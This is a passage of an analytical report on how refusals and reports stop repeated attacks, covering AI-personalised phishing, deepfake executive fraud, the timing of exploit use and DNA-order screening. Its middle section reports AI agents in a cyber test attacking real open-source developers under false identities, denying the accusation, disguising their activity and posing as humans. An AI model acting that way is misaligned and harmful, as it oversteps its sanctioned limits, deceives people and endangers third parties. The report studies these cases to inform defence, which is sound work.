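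With about 25 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for 54% runs from about 35% to 72%. The volunteers had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, so they had reason to expect messages from strangers. Employees at work would probably click less. The researchers tracked clicks through a unique link in each email, but had no comparable way to measure how many people reported the emails. Heiding's earlier experiment, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), had 112 participants. According to Czybik and colleagues, up to 44% clicked on AI-written emails and up to 79% on emails that people wrote using psychological techniques.

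The experiment by Czybik and colleagues, which covered 7,741 staff at the Technical University of Braunschweig, is much larger and closer to a real campaign. Personalised emails written by AI had a click rate of 10.0%, compared with 3.7% for a general email written by AI and 4.1% for one written by people. Personalised emails that a researcher wrote by hand did best, with 24 clicks from 99 recipients.

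Among people with information online, AI personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8. They clicked on 5.9% of the general emails delivered to them and 10.4% of the personal AI emails. The researchers conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the rate, but part of that difference comes from who received which email. Only people with information online could get a personal one, and they also clicked more on the general emails than other people did.

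This experiment also recorded only clicks. A week before the first email, the university had told staff to delete suspicious messages. Deleting a message protects the person who received it but not colleagues who received the same one. If everyone who recognised an email had followed that instruction, r would have been zero, and 50 recipients with a 10% click rate would have given the attacker a 99.5% chance of at least one click. At the same click rate, the two reporting rates from Verizon's earlier edition would give a 67% (at 5%) or 32% (at 21%) chance of a click before the first report.

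Personalisation may also make people less likely to report phishing emails. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated 35 AI-written emails, and the more personal an email seemed, the less suspicious they found it. These ratings don't measure reporting, but people have little reason to report an email they don't find suspicious.

If both effects hold in practice, together they help the attacker more than either would alone. In the example where p and r are both 10%, multiplying clicks by 1.8 would raise the attacker's chance of getting a click before the first report from 50% to 66%. If the people who did not click also became, say, a quarter less likely to report, the chance would be 72%.

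Results from real attacks do not yet show such an effect. According to the email security company Mimecast, Verizon's 2026 report found that AI-assisted text in malicious emails had doubled without a measurable rise in the success of phishing against organisations. However, Verizon's data end in November 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

AI may also help security teams withdraw a phishing message sooner after an employee reports it. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, identified 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. With only 18 legitimate emails in the test, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. Even a checker with that rate could save a security team much of the time it now spends on harmless mail, if it were used only on emails that employees had already reported.

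After confirming a report, a team still has to find the campaign's other emails. This is easy if everyone received the same text, but the Braunschweig emails were all different. When the researchers tested the university's commercial filter on them, it flagged only one of 3,949. Czybik and colleagues point out that the campaign reused sender names, which could have served as a reliable signal. As with the Lockheed Martin emails, defenders can find a whole series from one report if the messages share a searchable feature.

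### One email to each of fifty organisations

An attacker who will accept any target could instead send one email to each of 50 unconnected organisations. The chance that at least one recipient acts is again 99.5%, but reports can't lower it, because each organisation has no other copies to withdraw. If all 50 emails went to one organisation that withdrew them instantly after the first report, the chance would be only 50%.

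An attacker who sends one email to each of 50 organisations gives up control over which ones are breached. Each has only a 10% chance of being breached, while a single organisation that received all 50 emails would face a chance of between 50% and 99.5%, depending on how fast it responded.

Shared *blocklists*, which record known malicious senders, links and files, can let one organisation's reports help protect others it has no contact with. Lain and colleagues mention security companies that combine reports from many business customers, and large email providers that use their users' reports to train filters. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, collects reports from member companies, research partners and the public, according to its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). Heiding and colleagues encountered the effect by accident when they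 planned to use real spam from their own inboxes as the ordinary phishing email in their experiment. Many email programs blocked it, often because other people had already reported the same text or links.

If all 50 organisations used the same list, and a report at one of them instantly blocked the email at the rest, the attacker's chance of at least one success would fall to 50%, as if they were a single organisation. In practice, some will not use it. If 25 share a list and 25 do not, the average number of victims among those sharing falls from 2.5 to about 0.9, but the attacker's chance of at least one success across all 50 is still 96%.

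The list's speed matters as much as its membership. If all the emails go out at once and people react at the pace assumed earlier, a list that blocks the email half an hour after the first report still leaves the attacker with a 93% chance of success. Lists that take hours mainly protect organisations the campaign has not yet reached. The messages sent to different organisations must also share something the list can record. AI personalisation makes the text useless for this, but the sender or link may still be the same.

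Someone also has to pass the warning on. If a company receives a report, deletes its own copies of the message and tells no one, it protects its own staff but leaves the other 49 organisations no safer.

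## Targets and tools that allow one attempt

A mass phishing campaign can continue after many refusals because there are always other recipients. Some attacks depend on a single person, such as the programmer who decides which changes go into a piece of software. Others depend on a single tool that stops working once defenders have studied it. If the person becomes suspicious or defenders discover the tool, the attacker may not get a second attempt, and the stopping probability d is close to one. It is lower if the attacker can return under another identity or find another tool.

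### A malicious change to an open-source program

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks, in 122 runs. It had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers use to prevent misuse. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet, some aimed at real people unconnected to the test. AISI attributes 17 of these actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Mythos 5 actions came from nine of that model's 43 runs.

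The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. Gooding, in *UK Cyber Test*, explains that the agent searched the internet for terms from the fictional network and, by coincidence, found two real developers. It wrongly concluded that a machine on the simulated network would download their software, and that it could get in by making a malicious change to that software. This is called a *supply-chain attack* because it reaches a victim through something the victim uses.

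The software was on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change to an open-source program but a *maintainer* has to accept it. The agent used a false name to submit a bug fix with malicious code hidden inside. It also sent five file transfers from invented people. Two contained malicious code, and the other three urged the maintainer to accept the change. AISI could not establish whether anyone opened them.

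Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the change while looking for projects to help with and posted a public warning that it contained malware. The agent denied this, edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and considered continuing under a new identity. It also used a second account to pose as a German engineer who had reviewed the change and found it clean. Demir told Reuters (2026) that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. The maintainer eventually agreed with him and rejected the change.

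AISI learned of this from its own security monitoring, which flagged unusual traffic on 28 July. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour. It is not known whether a later approach under a new name would have worked.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and asks readers to interpret the incident with caution. It saw a small number of events under unusual conditions and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Errors in the instructions led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, although others misbehaved with correct instructions. AISI was also unsure whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent at one point reasoned that GitHub was probably real but still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

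The nine runs out of 43 are not a success rate, and they were not independent. One agent left its GitHub login details in a public place, and agents in other runs found them and took over the account. When GitHub suspended the account, several agents that had been using it lost access. One of them appealed the suspension while posing as a human.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later returned the model to just before it submitted the malicious change, this time simulating every reply. They included up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. When asked, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person if it had seen enough of this information, but it still attacked in every sample. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack,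 it did so in 3 of 25 samples.

Clear instructions had more effect on a newer model. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated open-source projects in 60 of 499 samples when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it. Astra often recognised that it might be in a simulation, so these rates may not carry over to real settings. But an agent that keeps going like this does not limit its own attempts, so any limit has to come from its operator or its target.

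### Recognising the same attacker again

A maintainer's refusal limits an attacker's further attempts only if the maintainer recognises the next approach as coming from the same source. Otherwise, the maintainer will judge it afresh, as an approach from a new stranger. Recognition may defeat only that approach, or it may lead to a lasting restriction, such as a decision to take no more changes from strangers.

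Suppose an attacker has ten identities and uses them one at a time. Each attempt has a 10% chance of success if the maintainer does not connect it with an earlier one, and no chance if the maintainer does.

| Chance of recognising each new identity | Attacker's overall chance if recognition defeats one approach | Attacker's overall chance if recognition ends the series |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 65% |
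| 50% | 43% | 18% |
| 90% | 18% | 11% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

The last column gives the result of the stopping formula, where d is the chance of recognition. If a maintainer recognises half of the new identities but deals with each one separately, the attacker's chance of success is more than twice what it would be under a lasting response. GitHub is better placed than a maintainer to respond in a lasting way, because it can suspend accounts across the whole site. It suspended the false accounts in this case, but only after the attack had failed.

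In the July incident, the second account supported the first attempt rather than making a new one, which makes failing to connect the accounts even more harmful. Suppose a maintainer thinks a change is as likely to be malicious as safe, and that independent reviewers approve 80% of safe changes and 20% of malicious ones. One approval then raises the chance that the change is safe to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. If the approvals come from whoever submitted the change, the chance should stay at 50%.

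Demir ran the code in an isolated container and used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help assess it, so he did not need to work out who was behind the accounts. During the test, the agent was briefly able to run commands inside the container, but it did not get out or obtain any login details. Once Demir knew what the code did, it no longer mattered how many people vouched for it. As with the installer in the Lockheed Martin emails, the malicious code stayed the same when the name changed.

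A maintainer who judges newcomers by their resemblance to a past attacker will also suspect some genuine ones. Suppose one newcomer in a hundred is the attacker returning, and the maintainer suspects 90% of the attacker's new identities and 5% of genuine newcomers. Only about 15% of the suspected newcomers would then be the attacker. Open-source projects depend on help from strangers, so most maintainers could not keep turning away everyone they suspect.

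Some targets have nobody who can refuse the first attempt. In a separate test by Anthropic, Mythos 5 published a malicious package directly to PyPI, a public library of software for the Python programming language. According to Gooding's account of the AISI incident, the package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it. The removal prevented further damage but came after the attack had succeeded.

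### Two fake executives

In July 2024 an executive at the carmaker Ferrari received WhatsApp messages that appeared to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The sender mentioned a big acquisition and asked for discretion. Lepido (2024) reports in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* that the executive then got a phone call from someone who convincingly imitated Vigna's voice and southern Italian accent. The caller gave a reason for the unfamiliar number and asked for help with a currency transaction.

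The executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the voice and asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up. Ferrari opened an internal investigation, which could have warned other executives. The company declined to comment, and the story comes from unnamed people familiar with the episode.

The question worked because a better imitation of the voice would not have helped the caller answer it. An attacker can train an AI model on recordings to imitate an accent, but the title of the book was not in them. Such a question works only while the answer stays private, so it is safer to ask about something the two people discussed face to face than about something in an email that an intruder may have read.

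Six months earlier, a similar fraud had succeeded at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm. An employee received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, then joined a video conference with what looked like the officer and other colleagues. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first but put the doubts aside. The fraudsters received HK$200 million, about US$25.6 million. The South China Morning Post reports that the money went to five bank accounts in 15 transfers over a week.

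The video was a recording. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to the city's legislature in June 2024, says the employee and the fraudster did not interact during the conference. The fraudster gave instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext, and continued by instant message. Any question that needed a specific answer would probably have exposed the fraud, as one did at Ferrari.

Both employees had doubts, but only one checked. For an attack like this, d is roughly the chance that the target becomes suspicious times the chance that a suspicious target checks. If 60% of people become suspicious and a third of those check, d is 20%. Training that makes everyone suspicious would raise it only to 33%, while a rule that anyone with doubts must call back on a known number could raise it to 60%. Two cases are too few to estimate the real proportions, and companies have little reason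 to publicise their losses or the calls they ended.

The fraudsters at Arup also needed the deception to last through 15 transfers. If each transfer had carried an independent 10% chance that somebody would check and stop the fraud, all 15 would have gone through only 21% of the time. With transfers of equal size, the average loss would have been about HK$95 million, less than half of what Arup lost. A check that rarely catches any single payment can still save a lot of money when a fraud needs many payments.

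News of one fraud does not necessarily protect the next target. On 20 May 2024, three days after Fortune named Arup, someone posing as another multinational's British finance chief contacted one of its employees. After a video conference of nearly 30 minutes, the employee was told to send nearly HK$4 million to a local account. The employee evidently did not connect the call with the Arup case. The Hong Kong authorities do not say whether the same people were responsible for both.

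### When to use a tool that may not survive

An attacker can sometimes deceive the same people again under another name, but can't keep using a software flaw once the developer fixes it and users install the fix. An attacker who has found a flaw nobody else knows about therefore has to decide whether a target is worth the risk of losing the use of that flaw.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, built a simple model of that decision. They call the tool a *resource*, which may combine several flaws with non-technical methods such as deception. Its *stealth*, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker uses it now. Its *persistence*, R, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker does not use it now. The paper writes persistence as P, but this report uses R to avoid confusion with the overall chance of success. The *stakes*, s,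 measure what the attacker would gain by using the tool this year. The attacker knows this year's stakes and how often each level occurs, but not when stakes will be high.

Let V be the value of having a working tool, and let w be the value today of a gain of 1 next year. Using the tool now is worth s + wSV, the immediate gain plus the chance of being able to use it again. Waiting is worth wRV. The attacker should therefore use the tool when

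s ≥ w(R − S)V.

The right-hand side is what the attacker loses by using the tool. It is high when the tool would stay usable if left unused but probably would not work again after being used.

To find V, suppose that the attacker uses the tool whenever the stakes reach some threshold. This happens in a share u of years, and the average gain in those years is G. Then V = u(G + wSV) + (1 − u)wRV, which gives

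V = uG / (1 − wR + uw(R − S)).

In one of Axelrod and Iliev's examples, the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. A gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain today, persistence is 0.8 and stealth is 0.4. The attacker can compare six policies.

| Use the tool when the stakes are at least | Value of the tool |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.47 |
| 2 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 5.77 |
| 4 | 5.43 |
| 5 | 4.58 |
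| 6 | 2.94 |

The attacker's best policy is to wait for stakes of 3 or more before using the tool. The decision rule gives the same answer, since 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.4) × 5.77 is about 2.1. At stakes of 2, using the tool is worth 4.08 and keeping it is worth 4.15, so keeping it is slightly better. At stakes of 3, using it is worth 5.08.

Rare but very high stakes make waiting more attractive. If the six levels were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the attacker would do best to wait for 8 or more, and so use the tool in half of all years instead of two thirds. If the stakes never change, waiting gains the attacker nothing. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals exploiting stolen credit card details, who should use a tool as soon as they can and for as long as they can.

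Stealth and persistence both make a tool more valuable, but high persistence favours waiting, because the tool will probably still work later, while high stealth favours using it, because it will probably survive use. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, relied on four previously unknown flaws, which made it fragile, since a fix for any one of them could disable it. But its designers had taken great care to hide its effects, and it went undetected for 17 months. Under the model, the best choice for a tool with low persistence, good stealth and high stakes is to use it at once, which is apparently what Stuxnet's owners did.

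Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when stakes are low or moderate, because an attacker may be saving better tools for a crisis. A quiet year is therefore weak evidence that p is low. The model is hard to apply with precision, since defenders seldom know which tools an attacker holds. Axelrod and Iliev say the greatest need is for a better understanding of how to estimate the gains and losses from using a tool.

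### How stealth differs from the stopping probability

The stopping probability d applies only when an attempt fails. Stealth applies whenever the attacker uses the tool, and a success can expose it as well. A stolen document may go unnoticed for years, but a factory that stops working will prompt an investigation. If e is the chance that a successful attempt exposes the tool, and d is now the chance that a failed one does, each use exposes it with probability

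x = pe + (1 − p)d.

If exposure always makes the tool useless and is unrelated to other ways of losing it, S = R(1 − x), where x is the chance that a use exposes the tool. In the example above, R is 0.8 and S is 0.4, so x is 50%. If the tool works 90% of the time and every failure exposes it, failures account for 10 of those 50 percentage points and successes for the other 40. An assessor who looked only at failures would greatly overestimate how long the tool would last.

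China's restriction of rare-earth exports in 2010 shows how an attacker can lose a tool by using it successfully. Rare earths are materials needed to make electronics and cars, and China controlled 97% of the world's exports. It halted exports during a dispute over a Chinese fishing captain whom Japan had detained, and Japan released him within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere so that China could not do the same again. Axelrod and Iliev think China would have done better to wait for a dispute with much higher stakes.

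An attacker also gains less from greater reliability when successes can expose the tool. Leaving aside the chance that someone else finds the flaw, a tool produces p/x successes on average before it is exposed. With d = 0.5 and successes that never expose the tool, raising p from 50% to 90% increases the average from 2 successes to 18. If successes also expose it half the time, the average rises only from 1 to 1.8, and would reach just 2 if the tool never failed. The average cannot exceed 1/e, so even when a model nearly always succeeds, a defender can shorten the life of its tools by investigating the break-ins.

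An exposed tool can remain useful against some targets, so stealth depends on the target as well as the tool. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study in which about 30% of published flaws still had no fix after a month, and many organisations are slow to install fixes that exist. They say Chinese cyber espionage lasted so long partly because, although vigilant targets often discovered it, others had not kept up with fixes for known flaws.

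### When AI makes tools cheap to replace

Axelrod and Iliev assumed that a lost tool was gone for good. AI models can now search local copies of software for new flaws, and the best can quickly turn them into working attacks. In a test that Gooding describes, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the source code of a web browser and let it work with up to 64 subsidiary agents. Human experts supervised but could not suggest ideas. The model found several unknown flaws and had a working attack after 29 hours. The test version turned out to lack some of the browser's normal protections, so the model spent another 12 hours adapting the attack to the official release. It took less than 12 hours to build an attack that raised a user's privileges on an operating system.

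If an attacker can always replace a lost tool at a cost of c, losing it costs c instead of V. The decision rule becomes

s ≥ w(R − S)c.

In the die example, a replacement cost of 2 lowers the threshold from about 2.1 to 0.7. The lowest stakes are 1, so the attacker should use the tool every year. The same is true for any replacement cost below about 2.8. An attacker who can easily find new flaws has little reason to save one for a crisis.

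Easier searching may also make stored tools less likely to last. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that over three years, other people independently rediscovered only about 3% to 5% of the flaws found in two popular browsers, which put persistence close to one. If software makers and their helpers run the same kind of search as attackers, they will probably find more of the same flaws. OpenAI disclosed what Astra found so that maintainers could fix it, and a fix would make a flaw useless to anyone who had been saving it. How far persistence falls depends on the number of flaws. If a program has a thousand and its maker fixes 50 a year at random, a stored flaw has a 95% chance of surviving the year. If the maker fixes 500, the chance is 50%.

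Lower persistence also leads to earlier use. If persistence in the die example fell from 0.8 to 0.4 and stealth from 0.4 to 0.2, the attacker should use the tool at any stakes, and its value would fall from 5.77 to 4.27. In 2014 Axelrod and Iliev expected similar effects from the growing trade in unknown flaws, including lower prices for each one. AI therefore strengthens their conclusion about persistence but weakens their model's case for patience. Low-stakes attacks may now show defenders more about what attackers can do, because fewer attackers are holding back their best tools.

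An alerted target stays alert even if the attacker has more tools. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and each failure has a 50% chance of making the tool unusable and, independently, a 20% chance of alerting the target so thoroughly that no further attempt can work. If the attacker has only one tool, each failure has a 60% chance of ending the attack. The overall chance of success is then 16%, even if the attacker is willing to keep trying indefinitely. With an unlimited supply of equally good tools, only alerting the target can end the attack, and the overall chance rises to 36%. That increase is equivalent to a few extra attempts.

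The same applies to invented identities, which AI also makes easier to create. A maintainer who has just caught a malicious change may examine every newcomer's code more closely for a while, even without linking them to the attacker. That lowers p for any attacker, though it also burdens honest contributors. But vigilance fades, and attackers can wait more easily when their tools are easy to replace. With persistence of 0.8, an attacker saving a single flaw has a 20% chance of losing it during a year's delay. An attacker who can find another in a few days loses little except time by waiting.

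## Refused orders for DNA and chemicals

Attackers can replace software tools and invented identities themselves, but someone who needs a particular chemical or custom-made DNA usually has to order it from a company. The company's staff can refuse the order and report it to the authorities. If they refuse it without reporting it, the buyer can try another company.

### An order for phenol

In December 2010 Khalid Aldawsari, a 20-year-old student in Lubbock, Texas, bought two chemicals he needed for a bomb. In late January he ordered another, phenol, which college chemistry classes use routinely. That order led to his arrest, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Resident Arrested on Charge of Attempted Use of Weapon*.

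Aldawsari had the phenol sent to a freight company, which was supposed to hold it for him. The freight company sent it back and called the police, and on 1 February the supplier reported the order to the FBI. Aldawsari falsely told the supplier that he was associated with a university and wanted the phenol for personal research. He became frustrated by the supplier's questions and cancelled the order. FBI agents monitored his email and searched his apartment twice that month. They found the chemicals from December, laboratory glassware, and a journal suggesting that he had been planning an attack for years. They arrested him about three weeks after the supplier's report.

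These were still allegations when the U.S. Department of Justice published them. A jury convicted Aldawsari in June 2012, and a judge sentenced him to life in prison that November. The department later said that the government's evidence included the supplier's report.

Carolina Biological Supply shipped Aldawsari's phenol order and realised one day later that it was suspicious, its chief executive, Jim Parrish, said in the Los Angeles Times' *FBI charges Saudi in alleged terrorism plot* (2011). The company told the FBI and asked for the phenol back. Staff at the freight terminal had separately become suspicious when Aldawsari phoned on 30 January and asked them to hold a package, according to FreightWaves' *Con-way Freight helps FBI arrest terror suspect*. Because goods take days to travel, both the supplier and the freight staff had time to correct the mistake.

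The report ended Aldawsari's plot because it led to an investigation. Taking the phenol back would probably not have stopped him alone, because he still had the other chemicals, and after cancelling the order he emailed himself instructions for making phenol.

For an attack that depends on purchases, the stopping probability d is roughly the chance that a supplier reports a refused order, times the chance that investigators follow up the report, times the chance that they reach the buyer in time. If these chances are 80%, 60% and 50%, d is 24%. Aldawsari made himself easy to reach by giving his real name and phone numbers, according to CBS News' *Texas bomb plot*. Checking customers' identities therefore keeps some attackers from buying and makes reports about the others more useful.

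An investigation can also stop a buyer from using materials they have already bought, as it did with the chemicals in Aldawsari's apartment. Suppose two companies refuse a buyer and a third fills the order. If each refusal has an independent 24% chance of leading investigators to the buyer before the buyer can use the material, the chance that at least one does so is 42%.

One case can't show how often reports have this effect. Officials publicise reports that lead to an arrest, but seldom those that nobody follows up. Without an effective investigation, an attacker may carry on even after visible failures, as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo did in the 1990s.

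### How DNA companies screen orders

DNA synthesis companies make DNA molecules from sequences that customers send them, then ship the molecules. Most orders are harmless, but some contain *sequences of concern*, which contribute to the harm a pathogen or toxin does. The legal analysis *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes a broad consensus that screening by suppliers is a key safeguard, because suppliers receive the orders and decide whether to fill them.

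*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how the screening of DNA orders developed. Some companies were screening voluntarily by the early 2000s. In 2006 a journalist from *The Guardian* had a short fragment of smallpox virus DNA delivered to a house in London, which led to calls for stricter regulation. Five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol.

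Under the protocol, software compares each order with databases of known sequences, including one of regulated pathogens. If it finds a worrying match, a human expert accepts the order, accepts it subject to further checks on the customer, or rejects it. The company also checks customers' names against government lists. Anyone who orders a sequence from a regulated pathogen must say what it is for, and members agree to supply such sequences only to legitimate laboratories.

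The protocol covers refusing and reporting orders as well as screening them. US government guidance from 2010 advised companies that could not resolve a concern to contact the weapons of mass destruction coordinator at the nearest FBI office. It also recommended keeping screening records for eight years, which matches the time limit for prosecuting people who possess certain biological agents without a peaceful reason. If one company's report leads to an investigation, investigators can use such records to find out what other companies sold to the same person.

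Reporting a customer is harder for a company than refusing an order. Epstein and colleagues point out that customers trust suppliers with valuable intellectual property, and that the industry is still working out how to balance this trust against its duty to warn the authorities. Human review is also expensive, and its share of the cost rises as DNA gets cheaper. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a faster, fully automated check against a regularly updated list of worrying sequences. Critics said the check would be less effective than what many companies already did, and its supporters withdrew the proposal within months.

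### What the law requires

No general law in the United States makes DNA companies screen their orders, although a company can be liable for supplying certain regulated sequences to an unauthorised customer. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy that uses federal research money to enforce screening. Anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

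To gain approval, a supplier has to verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. It must also send its orders to a *screener* that NIST has tested, and the screener will also report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI. The 2024 rules also asked suppliers to report suspicious orders, but relied on them to vouch for their own compliance. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the move to outside verification as the main change. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and remain ineligible for up to five years.

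The policy doesn't cover private companies or individuals who buy DNA without federal money. A supplier that also sells to federally funded buyers may screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to close this gap by combining two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* supports the proposed Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would require suppliers to screen both orders and customers. It also describes a similar bill in California, but warns that buyers could get around rules that differ from state to state.

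The United Kingdom published screening guidance in October 2024. It asks suppliers to verify every customer's identity and, for sequences from some regulated organisms, to request proof that the customer may legally have them. It also asks suppliers and users to keep records of orders containing sequences of concern for at least three years.

The European Union may go further. The Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, would make it a legal duty to screen orders and check that customers who order sequences of concern are legitimate. It was still under consideration when Epstein and colleagues published their review in June 2026. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules may also lead foreign companies to adopt screening, even without a treaty, to keep their access to the American market.

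The EU already has binding law for explosives. Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, bars members of the public from buying the most dangerous *explosives precursors* (chemicals that people can use to make explosives) without a licence from a member state. Businesses and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions in the chemicals it covers to a national contact point within 24 hours of becoming suspicious. They may refuse the sale, but they must report suspicious attempts to buy whether or not a sale goes through. The ban lowers the buyer's success probability p, and the duty to report raises d.

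| Rules | Status in late 2026 | What they ask of suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| US national policy on DNA and RNA orders | Binding through federal funding, fully from October 2027 | Screen orders, verify customers, report flagged orders, keep records for eight years |
| US Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Proposal | Screen orders and customers |
| UK screening guidance | Guidance | Screen orders, verify customers, keep records for three years |
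| EU Biotech Act | Proposal | Screen orders and check customers' legitimacy |
| EU Regulation 2019/1148 on explosives precursors | Binding law | Report suspicious transactions within 24 hours |

### The MIT exercise

In *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee that his team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had tested DNA suppliers with the FBI's approval. The team ordered DNA encoding fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies. The virus killed more than 50 million people, and federal researchers published its genome in 2005. The buyer had no ties to influenza research and claimed to work for an organisation that does not carry out laboratory experiments. Of the 38 companies, 36 shipped DNA, and together they sent enough to make the virus three times over.

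Neither the team nor the companies broke any law. Esvelt told the senators that the IGSC had asked Congress to regulate the industry. IGSC members did not want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised people, but nobody could tell them which researchers and projects were legitimate. Major American manufacturers have since endorsed legislation that would cover the whole US market, according to NTI. They have a commercial reason to do so, because companies that screen carefully now compete with companies that don't.

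Experts disagree about how close such a delivery brings someone to a weapon. Esvelt said that many high-school students could now assemble the pieces of DNA. Epstein and colleagues summarise the views of other specialists, who stress that obtaining DNA is only the first step of a complicated process and that much of the skill needed is hard to learn from written instructions. Esvelt also said that the 1918 virus might not cause a pandemic today. The exercise therefore measured how often companies accepted an order, not how often an attack would succeed.

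The acceptance rate was 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 82% to 99% if the companies decided independently. Sharing refusals among companies would make almost no difference unless they refused more often, because at that rate the first company a buyer approached would nearly always ship.

The test also couldn't measure the consequences of a refusal for a real attacker. The FBI already knew who was behind the orders, so a report from either of the two companies that did not ship would not have started a real investigation.

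### Ten companies that refuse nine orders in ten

Suppose screening improves until each of ten companies refuses 90% of dangerous orders, so p = 0.1 in the stopping model. If the companies decide independently and keep their refusals private (d = 0), a buyer who tries all ten has a 65% chance that at least one accepts. If the first refusal always stops the buyer (d = 1), the chance is 10%. If each refusal has a 24% chance of stopping the buyer, as in the example of a report and its investigation, the chance that a company accepts is 31%.

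The companies' decisions are probably not independent. Many follow the same guidance and use the same databases, so a sequence that one misses may get past the others too. The companies also differ in how carefully they check, and some don't screen at all. With the same average refusal rate of 90%, a buyer who approaches all ten in random order can therefore have very different chances of getting the order filled.

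| How the 90% refusal rate comes about | Chance of acceptance if refusals stay private | Chance if the first refusal stops the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides independently | 65% | 10% |
| All ten accept or refuse the same orders | 10% | 10% |
| One accepts everything and nine refuse everything | 100% | 10% |

If the companies keep refusals private, an assessor who knows only the average can't tell whether the ten companies protect as well as a single one would or offer no protection. Stopping the buyer after the first refusal removes this uncertainty, as long as the buyer doesn't know in advance which company is careless. If the buyer does know, the chance in the last row is 100% in both columns.

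Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological security, takes this problem into account in its goals for 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. It also wants to make it hard for bad actors to work out which suppliers might let an order through, a goal it calls strategic ambiguity.

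Ambiguity about which companies screen orders protects far more when a refusal has consequences for the buyer. Suppose 20% of companies do not screen and the rest screen without error. If a buyer can try again after every refusal, picking ten companies at random gives an 89% chance of finding at least one that doesn't screen. If the first refusal stops the buyer, the chance is 20%. The new American policy may reduce this ambiguity somewhat, since the government will publish a list of approved suppliers, but a company that is not on the list may still screen its orders.

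### Sharing refusals between suppliers

People have proposed ways to connect suppliers for more than twenty years. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church suggested a clearinghouse that would investigate matches with dangerous pathogens, look for related orders at other companies, and contact the police if necessary. When the US government drafted its 2010 guidance, some commenters asked for a list of approved customers. Officials rejected the idea as impractical, because companies would have to share their customer lists and update them too often. Ten years later, respondents to another consultation suggested that the government keep lists of trusted and restricted customers.

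NTI's summary of the 2026 policy lists no duty to tell other suppliers about a refused order. Warnings go to the authorities instead. A report to the FBI can still protect other suppliers if agents recognise the buyer and act quickly, but a company that receives the buyer's next order the same afternoon may not know about the refusal.

Confidentiality is one obstacle to sharing flagged orders, since an order can reveal what a customer is working on. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at MIT, compares orders with a database of dangerous sequences while both are encrypted. This protects the customer's designs and keeps people from using the database as a guide to dangerous sequences. A similar method might let companies compare flagged orders without showing them to each other.

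False alarms would remain a problem. Suppose one customer in 100,000 is malicious, and companies refuse 90% of malicious customers and 0.1% of legitimate ones. Fewer than one in a hundred refused customers would then be malicious. If every company automatically banned anyone another had refused, d would be close to one, but nearly all the banned customers would be innocent. The 2010 guidance gave customers no right to appeal a refusal, since companies already reserve the right to turn down orders for many reasons. That may be reasonable when a customer can go to a competitor, but it would be harder to defend if one refusal stopped them from buying from any company.

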